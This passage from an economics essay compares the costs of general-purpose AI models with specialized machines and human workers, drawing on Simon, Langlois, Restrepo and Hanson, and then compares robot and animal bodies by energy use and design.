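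Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the amount of computing biology used is a poor guide to how much engineers need, because engineers would use it so differently. Later models provide some evidence for this. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Google's PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens of training text, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. That exceeded the lifetime anchor, but PaLM was not transformative. DeepSeek-V3 used only slightly more computing, 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and was far more capable, so capability clearly depended on more than the amount of computing.

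The evolution anchor now looks much too high as an estimate of the computation needed for useful general abilities. Grok 4 can write programs and answer questions on most academic subjects, and its training took about 5 × 10^-15 times as much computation. Its developers needed so much less partly because they could start from text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

### One training run, many copies

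A trained model costs almost nothing to copy, so its owner can spread the cost of training over every use. The last column below is based on the assumption that the final training run used 9.6 percent of the computing needed to develop the model, as it did at OpenAI.

| Uses | Final run, per use | Energy of final run, per use | All development computing, per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | $490,000 | 310 MWh | $5.1 million |
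| 1 billion | $0.49 | 310 Wh | $5.10 |
| 1 trillion | $0.0005 | 0.31 Wh | $0.005 |

At a thousand uses, each use costs about as much as raising a person. At a billion, the final training run costs 49 cents per use, but its energy per use is still 500 times what Ostrovsky estimates for an entire chatbot reply. The most popular chatbots are used far more than a billion times. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026, by Ostrovsky's count, and if each sends ten messages a week, they send more than half a trillion in a year.

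Education offers no comparable saving. Raising a thousand people costs about a thousand times as much as raising one, or $530 million. Raising a billion would cost $530 trillion, nearly five times the world's annual output. Books and lectures are cheap to copy, but each student still has to spend years learning from them.

Still, a person also spreads the cost of an upbringing over many results. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years and produces one result an hour produces 80,000 results, so the upbringing costs $6.63 and takes about 220 watt-hours of food energy per result. Grok 4's final training run reaches the same cost per result after 74 million results of the same kind, and the same energy per result after 1.4 billion. Including all development computing raises the break-even point for cost to about 770 million results. A general-purpose model can reach such numbers because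 it works in many occupations at once, but a model for a small specialty might never do so.

Copying a model copies its mistakes as well as its abilities. If a model gets a point of tax law wrong, every copy will probably make the same mistake, whereas a thousand accountants will make different mistakes and can correct one another. The owner can correct all the copies at once, but only after someone notices the problem.

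### Retraining and learning on the job

The saving also depends on how long a model stays in use. Suppose a company spends $5.1 billion developing a model and replaces it after six months. Development adds about a cent to each use if the model is used half a trillion times in that period, but $28 if it is used a million times a day.

The recurring expense can be large for AI companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on computing to serve customers and at least $5.93 billion, about 2.5 times as much, on training, research and its own use of its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). OpenAI, which has around a billion users, split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving them in 2025, Epoch AI reports.

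Sales are beginning to cover these costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the same half-year and made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. It still had an operating loss of $693 million over the whole half-year.

Much of the research spending goes toward better models, and an owner satisfied with an old model could keep running it without training another. But its knowledge would slowly go out of date, and competitors would offer more. Competitors can also catch up cheaply by training their models on a leading model's answers. Denain and Wu note Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. This practice lowers the cost of general abilities for everyone else but makes it harder for the company that paid to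 develop them to recover its spending.

Unlike people, who keep learning after their schooling ends, most AI models in commercial use stop learning when their training ends. Their parameters stay fixed while they work, so a model does not carry a solution from one session to the next unless the software around it saves a note and supplies it again.

Notes are cheap when they cover what the job requires. If a company's procedures fill 50,000 tokens and the model reads them before every task at $3 per million tokens, they add 15 cents per task. A new employee who spends a month learning the same procedures at $40 an hour costs $6,400, enough for the model to read them about 43,000 times. But experienced workers know many things that nobody has written down, such as which customers need a phone call or which machine tends to jam. A model without that knowledge will repeat the same mistakes,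 and someone has to keep catching them.

A company can instead train its own version of a model on its records. This makes the learning last, but the company then has to run a separate copy. For DeepSeek-R1, that takes at least four B200 chips, which together rent for about $32 an hour at the median price. If the copy handles one task at a time, the rent alone is 80 percent of a $40 hourly wage. If it handles 100 at once, the rent is 32 cents per task-hour. Developers can reduce the expense by storing only a small set of changes for each customer and sharing the rest of the model, though these changes may not hold everything a worker learns in years on the job.

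## Whether it pays to build one machine for many tasks

Even if engineers can build a general-purpose machine, buyers may do better with specialized machines for common tasks and people for everything else. This economic form of the cost argument doesn't depend on any limit to what machines can do, and it is almost as old as AI research. *What have computers to do with management?*, a 1959 RAND Corporation paper, held that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economics.

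### Simon's forecast for 1985

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, developed the idea in a 1960 essay about work in 1985, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" He expected machines to be technically able to replace people in every function of an organization well before then. But he added that this did not settle "how we shall use them".

By 1960, machines supplied most of the power that industry used and did many simple, repetitive tasks. Simon wrote that people kept their greatest advantage in using their brains as flexible, general-purpose problem solvers, using their senses and hands flexibly, and having legs that could carry these abilities over rough ground as well as smooth. The economist Richard Langlois quotes the passage at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002).

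Simon thought machines would match the brain's problem solving within about ten years, which was far too early. He considered eyes, hands and legs much harder to replace, and Langlois found that engineers were still far from matching them four decades later. Simon seems to have expected that, as automation spread, people would move from assembly work and routine maintenance into design, management and personal service.

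### Langlois's case for narrow machines

Langlois argued that machines would stay narrow for economic reasons even if AI improved. A narrow machine pays when buyers want large numbers of the same thing. In Adam Smith's day, ten workers who divided up the job could make 48,000 pins a day, or nearly 5,000 each. By Karl Marx's time, one person minding four machines could make almost 600,000, and by 1980 one person with 24 machines could make about 6 million. Being able to do other tasks would not make a pin machine any better at making pins.

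Narrow machines need predictable surroundings. Simon pointed out that we can cope with a complicated environment either by building something that can adapt to it or by simplifying it. The first explorers of the American West walked and climbed. Once enough people were moving west, railroad companies laid tracks, and locomotives could carry far more than any walker, but only where the tracks went. Langlois claims that changing the environment is almost always cheaper than building a machine that can adapt to it.

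People deal with the variation that machines can't handle. Langlois distinguishes variation within a known list of possibilities from variation that nobody has listed. Dell's automated system could assemble a computer from any combination of parts on its menu, but it could not supply a part that wasn't on the menu. Doctors handle unlisted variation when they turn a patient's complaints and test results into a diagnosis that nurses and pharmacists can act on.

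Langlois's argument for narrow machines is strong for goods made in large numbers, such as pins, and much weaker for rare tasks. A narrow machine pays only if its task comes up often enough, so the remaining work needs something flexible. In 2002 that meant people, because no machine had enough common sense. But Langlois also observes that a computer is general-purpose in an economic sense, since a new program gives it a new job. A machine that could take on unfamiliar tasks without a new program would compete with people for the work that narrow machines leave over, and the advantages of narrowness would not protect those people.

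### What comparative advantage guarantees

Comparative advantage gave Simon and Langlois another reason to expect people to keep working. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if their productivity relative to another worker or machine is higher in that task than in others. Simon imagined computers that were a thousand times as fast as bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times as fast as stenographers at taking dictation. He concluded that businesses would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

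Suppose a person can finish one account or one letter an hour, while a machine can finish 1,000 accounts or 100 letters. An office needs 800 letters a day and has 100 people and one machine, all working eight hours a day.

| Who writes the letters | Letters a day | Accounts a day |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | 800 | 800 |
| The people | 800 | 8,000 |

The office handles 7,200 more accounts a day when it gives the letters to people, because the machine could handle ten accounts in the time it spends on one letter, while a person could handle only one.

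Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, which cites Simon, calls this the standard rebuttal to people who fear that machines will replace them. It implies that people and machines can both be fully employed, however productive each is. But full employment does not guarantee a living wage. An hour of a person's letter writing saves the machine 36 seconds. If the office can rent more machines at $1,000 an hour, it will pay a person at most $10 an hour to write letters, and if the rent falls to $100, at most $1.

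The division of work also depends on machines being scarce. With ten machines, the office can finish 8,000 accounts in eight machine-hours and use the other 72 to write 7,200 letters, so machines do both jobs. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that this is why comparative advantage would not stop automation. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it produces both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

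Restrepo studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing, and in which the amount of computing grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy production and science as examples. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. People may also keep some supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, which the economy can grow without. A person who competes with computers earns

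wage = price of computing × computing needed to replace the person

If the person can do several tasks, the relevant amount is the one for the task that needs the most computing, because the person saves the most on that task.

If 10^15 operations a second were enough to replace a person, the wage could not exceed $5.33 an hour, the cost of that much computing at the median B200 rent. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a brain, which would put the ceiling between $53 and $5,330 an hour. Current prices therefore don't show whether the ceiling would hurt most workers. Computing is also still scarce. Based on an estimate for early 2023, Restrepo puts the world's total at about 10^21 operations a second, enough to replace only a million people at 10^15 each.

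Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before such machines existed. A representative group of workers could always withdraw from the rest of the economy and produce what they used to, so they would not have to accept less than that for their work. Some workers could still lose badly even if total wages did not fall. The argument fails if the group needs land or energy and the owners of computers can outbid it.

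The economist Robin Hanson (2001) argued in *Economic growth given machine intelligence* that while computers do only a few jobs, they raise wages by making the remaining human jobs more valuable. Once computers do most jobs, wages fall nearly as fast as the price of computers, and could end up below what a person needs to survive. If that price halves every two years, as in Hanson's example, a $40 hourly wage falls to the US minimum in about five years. Machines could go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in four years if the economy grows fast, computer prices keep halving every two years, and people's advantage over machines is only three times as large at the three-quarter mark as at the one-quarter mark.

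The two models differ mainly in what happens to the value of computing. In Hanson's model, investors keep adding machines until an extra one is worth only what it costs, and that cost keeps falling. In Restrepo's, output eventually grows in proportion to computing, so each unit keeps its value and wages level off. Both economists expect machines to earn most of the income in the end. Hanson notes that people could still be rich if they owned enough machines, and that wages could keep rising if owners wanted services only people can provide.

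Restrepo argues that much of today's work may never be automated, though Fortune (2026) reported the paper as making the stronger claim that most human work won't be. Where people keep such work, they do so because enough of them can do it at wages too low to justify using computers. That would keep general machines out of some jobs, but it would not make the machines too expensive to build.

### When one general machine is cheaper

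Suppose that buyers have N tasks of k different kinds. A special machine for one kind has a fixed cost Fs and costs c per task to run. A general machine has a fixed cost Fg and costs c + d per task, where d is the extra running cost of a machine with more abilities than the task needs. The totals are

special machines: k·Fs + N·c

general machine: Fg + N·(c + d)

The N·c cancels, so the general machine is cheaper when

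k > (Fg + N·d)/Fs

If the general machine costs $100 million to develop, each special machine costs $1 million, there are 10 million tasks, and d is $5, the threshold is ($100 million + $50 million)/$1 million, or 150 kinds of task.

The economic form of the cost argument also includes people as an alternative. Suppose a special machine costs $5 per task to run, so the general machine costs $10, and a person costs $40. The 10 million tasks then cost the following in total:

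| Kinds of task | Tasks of each kind | Special machines | General machine | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500,000 | $70 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| 150 | about 67,000 | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | $1.05 billion | $200 million | $400 million |

In the last row, a special machine would save $35 on each of 10,000 tasks, or $350,000, which doesn't cover its $1 million fixed cost. If no general machine exists, people do this work, as Langlois expected. The general machine saves only $30 per task, but savings on tasks of any kind go toward its cost. It takes about 3.3 million tasks in all to cover that cost.

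Real work is less evenly spread. Suppose ten common kinds of task account for half of the 10 million, and 990 rare kinds account for the rest. Special machines for the common kinds cost $35 million in all. If a general machine does the rare tasks, the total is $185 million, compared with $200 million for using the general machine for everything. If people do the rare tasks, the total is $235 million.

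The best combination here includes both types of machine. Once a general machine exists, a special one is worth adding only for a kind of task that comes up more than Fs/d times, or 200,000 times in this example. The general machine saves $30 on each of the 5 million rare tasks, so it is worth building at any fixed cost below $150 million. Above that, special machines and people are cheaper, and the cost argument is right for this market.

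Nobody can count kinds of task precisely. Translating French and translating Spanish might be one kind or two, depending on whether a single special machine can do both. The formula also assumes that buyers know all the kinds in advance. When a new kind of task appears, they have to pay for another special machine, while a general machine may already be able to do it.

### General and special processors

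Computer chips have shifted both toward general-purpose designs and toward specialized ones. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel to make a chip for a calculator. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) describes how Intel instead designed the 4004, a chip that programmers could adapt to any kind of computing. General-purpose processors then took over most of the market.

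Electric motors, unlike computer processors, went from general-purpose to specialized. Early in the 20th century, Hamilton-Beach sold a universal motor for $11.50 that could drive several household appliances, at a time when a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. Today each appliance has its own motor, from small ones in fans to powerful ones in blenders. Thompson and Spanuth attribute the difference to the rate of improvement. General-purpose processors improved so fast that specialized chips soon lost their advantage, whereas powerful motors stayed expensive.

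The advantage of general processors has shrunk since then. Their performance per dollar rose by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, so within two years they could match a specialized chip that had started out twice as fast. Since 2008, according to Thompson and Spanuth, the rate has been below 10 percent, and catching up takes more than seven years.

The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* (2019) reports a calculation of how fast a special chip had to be to be worth developing for an application that needs about 83,000 processors. It had to be 100 times as fast as a general-purpose one in 2000–2004, but only twice as fast in 2008–2013. The article also reports an estimate that adapting software to a special chip costs $11 per line of code, so a program with a million lines would add $11 million to the fixed cost.

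Deep learning, the method behind modern language models, was one of the applications that moved to specialized chips. This hardware has made general-purpose programs cheaper, and the models that run on it have become more general. Neural networks for text, images and speech use much the same arithmetic, so one type of chip can run them all. Graphics cards such as the RTX 5090 do this arithmetic far faster than a desktop's main processor.

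### One model or many

Developers of language models face the same choice. In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained partly on financial documents. Training took about 1.3 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.6 million at $2 an hour. If every specialized model cost that much and a general model cost no more to run, Grok 4's $490 million final training run would pay for itself once the model handled 189 kinds of task. DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million run would pay for itself at three. These figures exclude the cost of earlier research and experiments.

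OpenAI's general model GPT-4 soon outperformed Bloomberg's model on some financial tasks. "Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?" (Li et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 answered 76 percent of a set of questions about financial reports correctly, compared with 43 percent for BloombergGPT. But on some simpler tasks, such as picking out names in a text, small models trained only for that task did better than GPT-4.

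Narrow programs are also hard to beat on simple tasks that come up very often. At o1's price of about 2 cents per two-digit addition, an ordinary program that cost $10,000 to write and almost nothing to run would pay for itself after 500,000 additions.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler made a broader case for specialized systems, arguing that a large collection of AI services could do everything people might want from a single general-purpose agent. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep expanding to cover new tasks. Drexler distinguished the ability to learn from the abilities a system has learned, because one general learning method can produce many narrow systems. He also pointed out that a narrow task can require broad knowledge, as translation requires knowing a great deal about the world.

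If AI makes special systems much cheaper to develop, as Drexler expected, a general system must handle more kinds of task to be the cheaper choice. In the earlier example, cutting the cost of each special machine from $1 million to $10,000 raises the threshold from 150 kinds of task to 15,000.

The main economic reply is that separate systems have to learn many of the same things. Models for law, medicine and accounting all need to read, reason and do arithmetic. Suppose that each special system's fixed cost consists of S for skills that every task needs and u for skills particular to one task. Building k special systems costs k·(S + u), but a general system can learn the shared skills once, for a total of S + k·u. It saves (k − 1)·S and is cheaper overall when

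(k − 1)·S > N·d

If shared skills account for $900,000 of each special system's $1 million, and N and d are as before, the general system becomes cheaper once there are 57 kinds of task. Learning all 57 costs it $6.6 million, far less than the $100 million assumed earlier.

Skills that many tasks share can account for much of the cost of training a language model. In research that the BabyLM organizers cite, models needed billions of tokens before they could learn a task from a prompt, and few single tasks come with that much text. A developer who trained a separate model for each task would have to supply most of that text again for each one.

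But developers can share training across tasks without using one model for all the work. They can train a broad model once and then make smaller, cheaper versions for common tasks, which saves on both training and running costs. This fits Drexler's picture well. The approach works less well for tasks too rare to justify their own version, and for jobs that mix many kinds of task, because each transfer between systems takes time and can lose information.

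A single model can also contain specialized parts. DeepSeek-R1 uses only about 6 percent of its parameters for each token, so most of its breadth adds little computation. Buyers pay for results, so it makes little difference to them whether such a model counts as one general system or a collection of narrow ones.

### The "no free lunch" theorems

The argument from shared training works only if different tasks have something in common. Some mathematical results appear to count against this. In 1997 David Wolpert and the computer scientist William Macready proved that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Wolpert had proved similar results for learning from examples. People sometimes cite these "no free lunch" theorems as proof that general-purpose intelligence is impossible.

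Suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. There are eight possible three-digit sequences. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for four of them, and the opposite rule is right for the other four. If all eight sequences are equally likely, no rule can do better than guessing.

But the tasks people care about have far more in common than problems picked at random from all possible ones. Objects usually stay where someone put them, and sentences usually follow a grammar. Almost all possible problems have no pattern to find. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign a yes or no to every string of 20 binary digits, and programs of up to 1,000 binary digits can express fewer than 2^1,001 of them. A machine can do well on a wide range of practical tasks, and its bad results on patternless problems that nobody needs solved will offset this in the average.

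The theorems establish that a learner needs assumptions that suit its tasks. Brains need such assumptions as much as machines do, so if this requirement ruled out useful general-purpose machines, it would rule out people too. The theorems also don't account for the costs of developing and running a system, so they cannot show whether one machine for 150 kinds of task is cheaper than 150 single-task machines.

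## Robot bodies compared with animal bodies

Much of the work that narrow machines leave to people needs hands, legs and eyes as well as a brain. In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing considered making a thinking machine by replacing every part of a man with machinery. It would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, mechanical arms and an electronic brain. Turing thought this was probably the sure way to succeed, but he rejected it as "altogether too slow and impracticable". With the techniques of the time, the machine would be immense even if its brain stayed in one place and controlled the body from a distance. It would also have to roam the countryside to learn, which would endanger the public.

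He preferred to start with a brain that had almost no body, and suggested that it work on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of these, but doubted that it was feasible because it seemed to depend too much on senses and movement. Language models have since learned languages from text alone, while building a capable body has taken longer.

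### Dennett on the price of a conscious robot

Daniel Dennett (1994), in *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*, argued that conscious robots are possible in principle but might cost too much to make. In another version of the lecture, *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, he made the stronger claim that they will probably always cost too much. He compared the problem to making a gall bladder from individual atoms, which nobody will ever do even though a gall bladder consists only of atoms.

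The argument rests on how complicated a body is. A person has trillions of parts if we count large molecules, and a single cell contains machinery that engineers can't yet build. Even the microbes that live in us might matter. Dennett wrote that if consciousness needed all of this, making one conscious robot would far exceed the planet's entire scientific and engineering resources for millennia, and he asked who would pay for it.

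But he doubted that consciousness needs all of this, because engineers have often replaced a complicated natural part with a much simpler one. An artificial heart valve works well, although it is orders of magnitude simpler than a natural one. He expected the same of artificial ears and eyes, and saw no reason for the substitutions to stop before the brain. Most substitutes would lose some function. Mechanical heart valves, for example, don't heal or grow, and people who have them usually take blood thinners for life.

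The enormous price Dennett describes applies only if the fine detail of a body is necessary. Stiefel and Coggan's estimate of the power a machine mind would need likewise depends on the assumption that the fine detail of a brain is necessary.

His claim is also about consciousness, while the cost argument is about useful work. Even if consciousness did require every molecule, useful robots would be unaffordable only if their work required consciousness, and nobody has shown that moving boxes or cleaning floors does. Equally, a cheap robot that could do every job in a warehouse would not prove that conscious robots are cheap.

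### What became of Cog

Dennett was helping to design a humanoid robot called Cog at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MIT News (1994) described it as a serious attempt at "something approaching general purpose cognitive abilities". The project's leader, Rodney Brooks, said he would know it had succeeded "when the graduate students feel bad about switching off the robot".

Brooks originally planned to work upward from robot insects to an iguana, a cat and perhaps a human. Bryson (2006), who was a student on the Cog project, recalls in *The attentional spotlight* that Brooks decided in 1992 to go straight to a human, but to make it a two-year-old. Cog had a head, a torso and two arms, but no legs. Its eyes could fix on about three points a second, compared with four or five for a person. The team intended it to learn from people as an infant does, with graduate students acting as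 its mother.

The robot's brain was equivalent to 64 Macintosh II computers, each with a megabyte of memory. If each could execute a few million instructions a second, the whole brain had a few millionths of the speed that Moravec thought was needed to match a human brain. Dennett called it a big wager that this would be enough to control humanlike activity in real time, and wrote that the project would be "forlorn" if the estimate was too optimistic by even a factor of ten.

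In its first funding proposal, the team said that consciousness, as Dennett's theory describes it, would emerge in Cog by 1996. Development had stopped by 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum. Bryson writes that the project never came close to testing Dennett's ideas as the team had hoped. One reason was that perception proved extremely difficult. Interpreting camera images takes a great deal of stored knowledge, and the team had started from a design that allowed its modules almost no memory.

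In a March 2009 interview with Big Think, Dennett said that the team "sort of knew we weren't going to succeed" but expected to learn from trying. Bryson, however, writes that some students thought the project was doomed but none of the faculty did.

Cog's failure is weak evidence of what a capable robot would cost. The team had very slow computers and no proven way to train a robot from experience, so a larger budget might not have helped. The failure does show how badly experts could misjudge which parts of the job were hard.

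### A robotic bird

In the same interview, Dennett imagined a robotic bird that weighed three or four ounces (85 to 113 grams) and could fly around a room, catch flies and land on a twig. He thought it was possible in principle but would cost much more than sending people to the Moon. The Apollo program cost about $26 billion at the time, or more than $250 billion in today's money.

The DelFly Nimble, a robot that researchers at Delft University of Technology presented in 2018, weighs 29 grams, light enough to fly around a room. It flaps four wings and can hover and turn sharply, but its battery lasts only about five minutes in a hover. The blackpoll warbler, a songbird about half as heavy, crosses the western Atlantic in a nonstop flight of two or three days.

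The robots that have landed on branches are heavier. In 2021 William Roderick, Mark Cutkosky and David Lentink at Stanford attached a pair of mechanical legs, modeled on those of a peregrine falcon, to a four-rotor drone. When the drone hits a branch, cables in the legs work like tendons and turn the force of the impact into grip, so the claws close in about 20 milliseconds. The robot also caught objects that people threw to it. In 2022 Raphael Zufferey and colleagues got a robot with flapping wings to land on a branch autonomously. That robot weighed 700 grams, six to eight times as much as Dennett's bird.

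The Dutch company PATS developed small drones that hunt moths in greenhouses and kill them with their propellers. The drones can be light because the cameras that find the moths stay on the ground.

None of these machines can do all three things, and fitting the three abilities into 100 grams would be much harder than building them separately. But their budgets have been far smaller than Apollo's. DARPA, the US defense research agency, spent about $4 million on the Nano Hummingbird, a 19-gram flapping robot with a camera that AeroVironment demonstrated in 2011. If Dennett's bird cost a hundred times as much, that would still be less than 2 percent of Apollo's cost, even before adjusting Apollo's cost for inflation.

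Dennett's estimate is more plausible for a machine that also lives on the flies it catches, heals its own injuries and lays eggs. He said that nobody needs such a copy, because there are already plenty of birds and small surveillance robots don't have to mimic them perfectly. His example is good evidence that copying an organism would be a poor investment, but not that building a machine with a few of the organism's abilities would be one.

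### Cost of transport

The energy that different bodies use to move can be compared directly. The cost of transport is the energy used, divided by weight times distance. For something that moves steadily, this is the same as

cost of transport = P/(mgv)

where P is power, m is mass, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 meters per second squared) and v is speed. The result has no unit, so it can compare a rat with an airliner.

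Ranger, a two-legged walking robot from Cornell University, provides a simple case. Nautilus' *Why Animals Run Faster than Robots* (2024) reports that it walked 65 kilometers on one battery charge in 30 hours and 49 minutes, an average of 0.59 meters a second. Its builders gave its mass as 9.9 kilograms and its average power as 16 watts, including its computers. Its cost of transport was therefore

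16/(9.9 × 9.81 × 0.59) = 0.28

A 70-kilogram person walking at 1.25 meters a second uses about 250 watts, which gives a cost of transport of 0.29. Excluding the 83 watts the person would use at rest reduces this to about 0.2.

*Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) puts Ranger's value at half that of human walking. The ratio depends on how fast the person walks and whether their resting energy is included. By the figures above, Ranger and a person walking at a normal pace are about equal.

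Other legged robots have been much less efficient. In 2005 Steven Collins and colleagues estimated a cost of transport of 3.2 for Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot. *Minimally Actuated Walking* points out that the motors in such robots are at least three to five times as efficient as muscle, so the waste comes from the way the robots walk. Asimo walked with bent knees and used its motors to control every joint throughout each step, whereas people let their legs swing partly by themselves.

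Passive-dynamic walkers have no motors and walk down a gentle slope with their legs swinging like pendulums. All of their energy comes from losing height, so their cost of transport equals the sine of the slope's angle, which is 0.05 for a slope of 3 degrees. The walking robot Ranger uses small motors to replace the energy that a passive walker gets from the slope.

Four-legged robots are now closer to animals in efficiency. Boston Dynamics' Spot weighs about 33 kilograms and operates for about 90 minutes on a 564-watt-hour battery, an average of 376 watts. If it moved at its top speed of 1.6 meters a second throughout, its cost of transport would be 0.7. A standard formula for running mammals' energy use gives about 0.5 for an animal of the same weight at that speed. This fits a review by Shi and Pikul (2025), which found that the efficiency of mobile robots modeled on animals is comparable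 to that of the animals.

Small robots may be further behind animals in energy efficiency than large robots are. According to *Ethorobotic rats for rodent behavioral research*, a rat running as hard as it can uses about 7 watts, while robotic rats average 13.4 watts and move more slowly.

In level flight at constant speed, an aircraft's lift equals its weight, and its thrust equals its drag. The power needed is drag times speed, so the cost of transport is the ratio of drag to lift, divided by the engine's efficiency. An airliner's lift is about 17 times its drag, and its engines turn about 35 percent of the fuel's energy into useful work. Its cost of transport is therefore 1/17 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.17.

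The bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, flies nonstop from Alaska to New Zealand. If it burns 250 grams of fat over 11,500 kilometers and its weight averages 400 grams during the flight, its cost of transport (the energy used per unit of weight and distance) is about 0.2. An airliner has about the same cost of transport but flies more than ten times as fast.

| | Approximate cost of transport |
|---|---|
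| Electric car | 0.03 |
| Passive-dynamic walker on a 3-degree slope | 0.05 |
| Person on a bicycle | 0.08 |
| Airliner | 0.17 |
| Godwit on migration | 0.2 |
| Ranger | 0.28 |
| Person walking | 0.29 |
| Mammal of Spot's weight and speed | 0.5 |
| Spot | 0.7 |
| Asimo | 3.2 |

The most efficient machines in the table don't copy the way animals move. Wheeled machines don't have to lift and catch their bodies with every step, and fixed-wing aircraft don't use energy to flap their wings. But like Simon's locomotives, wheels work best on prepared ground. *Terrestrial Bioinspired Robots* notes that wheeled and tracked vehicles are much less mobile on mountains, rubble and soft soil.

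A vehicle with a low cost of transport can still use a lot of energy on a trip if it is heavy. An 1,800-kilogram electric car that consumes 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometers uses 540 joules per meter, while a walking person uses 200. The car is about ten times as efficient for its weight, but a person driving alone uses 2.7 times as much energy as a person walking.

At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, Spot uses less than 6 cents' worth of electricity an hour. Its battery is a greater limitation, because an eight-hour shift at the same power would take more than five full charges. Shi and Pikul found that robots store less than a tenth as much energy for their weight as animals do. Better legs would extend a robot's range but hardly change the hourly cost of its work.

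### Good parts, worse runners

McCulloch's cost argument depended on artificial parts being much worse than natural ones. Burden and colleagues examined whether this is still true for running, by which they mean all movement on legs. Animals outperformed robots in range, agility and robustness. The robot Ranger needed a smooth track, and a small rock could have made it fall. Horses cope with a 20-fold increase in weight as they grow, and many insects and lizards can run after losing a limb.

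They then divided runners into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. For the first three, machines are often better:

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Energy stored per kilogram of fuel | Animals have over twice as much as engines and 50 times as much as batteries |
| Speed of refueling | Filling a gas tank is about ten times as fast as digesting food or charging a battery |
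| Stiffness of the frame for its weight | Carbon fiber is 3 to 5 times as good as bone |
| Strength of the frame for its weight | Carbon fiber is about 10 times as good as bone |
| Torque per kilogram | Muscle is 2 to 5 times as good as a motor without gears, but gears can close the gap |
| Peak power per kilogram | Electric motors are at least 10 times as good as muscle |
| Efficiency of muscles and motors | About 30 percent for muscle, over 90 percent for the best motors |

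Animals have a clear advantage over robots only in stored energy. In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, a commentary on the research, Burden (2024) points out that gas stations and electrical outlets remove this advantage where they are available. The researchers concluded that animals run better because their parts work better together.

A single part of an animal's body can also do several jobs. Kaushik Jayaram, one of the researchers, explains in CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why* (2024) that a thigh muscle moves the leg, makes its own power from fat and sugar, and contains nerves that sense pressure and pain. A robot usually has a separate motor, battery and sensor for these jobs. Changes that make a robot run faster can also make it worse at turning. Jayaram helped design HAMR-Jr, a robot small enough to sit on a penny, which is as fast as a cheetah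 for its size but moves poorly sideways and over bumps. A cockroach, by contrast, can run on gravel, climb walls and squeeze through cracks.

The case for integration works by elimination, so it depends on whether the team measured every relevant property of the parts. If the parts seem equal but the whole is worse, the cause could be integration or a property that nobody measured. Burden accepts that the usual measurements of parts do not predict how well a robot runs, and argues that engineers need new measurements of how parts work together.

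Another explanation is that robots have worse control. *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* finds that robot joints and limbs perform at least as well as human ones but calls robot control "extremely primitive". Nautilus reports that control was also an exception in the research by Burden and his colleagues, because brains contain far more neurons than the chips in the comparison.

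Burden doubts that the number of neurons is the reason. He cites a parasitic wasp that destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons before it becomes an adult. With fewer than 400 left, it can fly, recognize the insects it lays its eggs in, and infect them. "If you gave me 400 neurons, I think I'd struggle to invert a pendulum," he writes. He also argues that even with perfect information about a robot and its surroundings, engineers would not know how to use it to make the robot run well.

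If he is right, robots are held back mainly by our limited knowledge of how to design and control a body. Developing that knowledge is a fixed cost, because once one team has a working design, others can copy it. Animal bodies evolved very slowly. Burden and his colleagues estimate that animals have had up to ten million times as many generations as robots, but engineers, unlike evolution, can search for better designs deliberately.

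### A faster robot from heavier legs

A recent robot supports the idea that better integration can improve robots in ways that better motors alone did not. In *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe BP2, a 36-kilogram four-legged robot they built. It reached 10.74 meters a second on concrete, 22 percent faster than the previous outdoor record for four-legged robots, set by the larger WildCat. BP2 also ran 100 meters in 12.2 seconds and reached 13.2 meters a second on a treadmill.

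Designers usually make a robot's legs as light as possible because light legs are easier to control, but cheetahs and greyhounds have heavy legs. Tao and colleagues started from the physicist Christiaan Huygens's 1665 observation that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam began to swing in step. Each pendulum moved the beam slightly, and the beam moved the other pendulum. A running robot's body connects its legs in a similar way, so the swing of one leg can help to move another.

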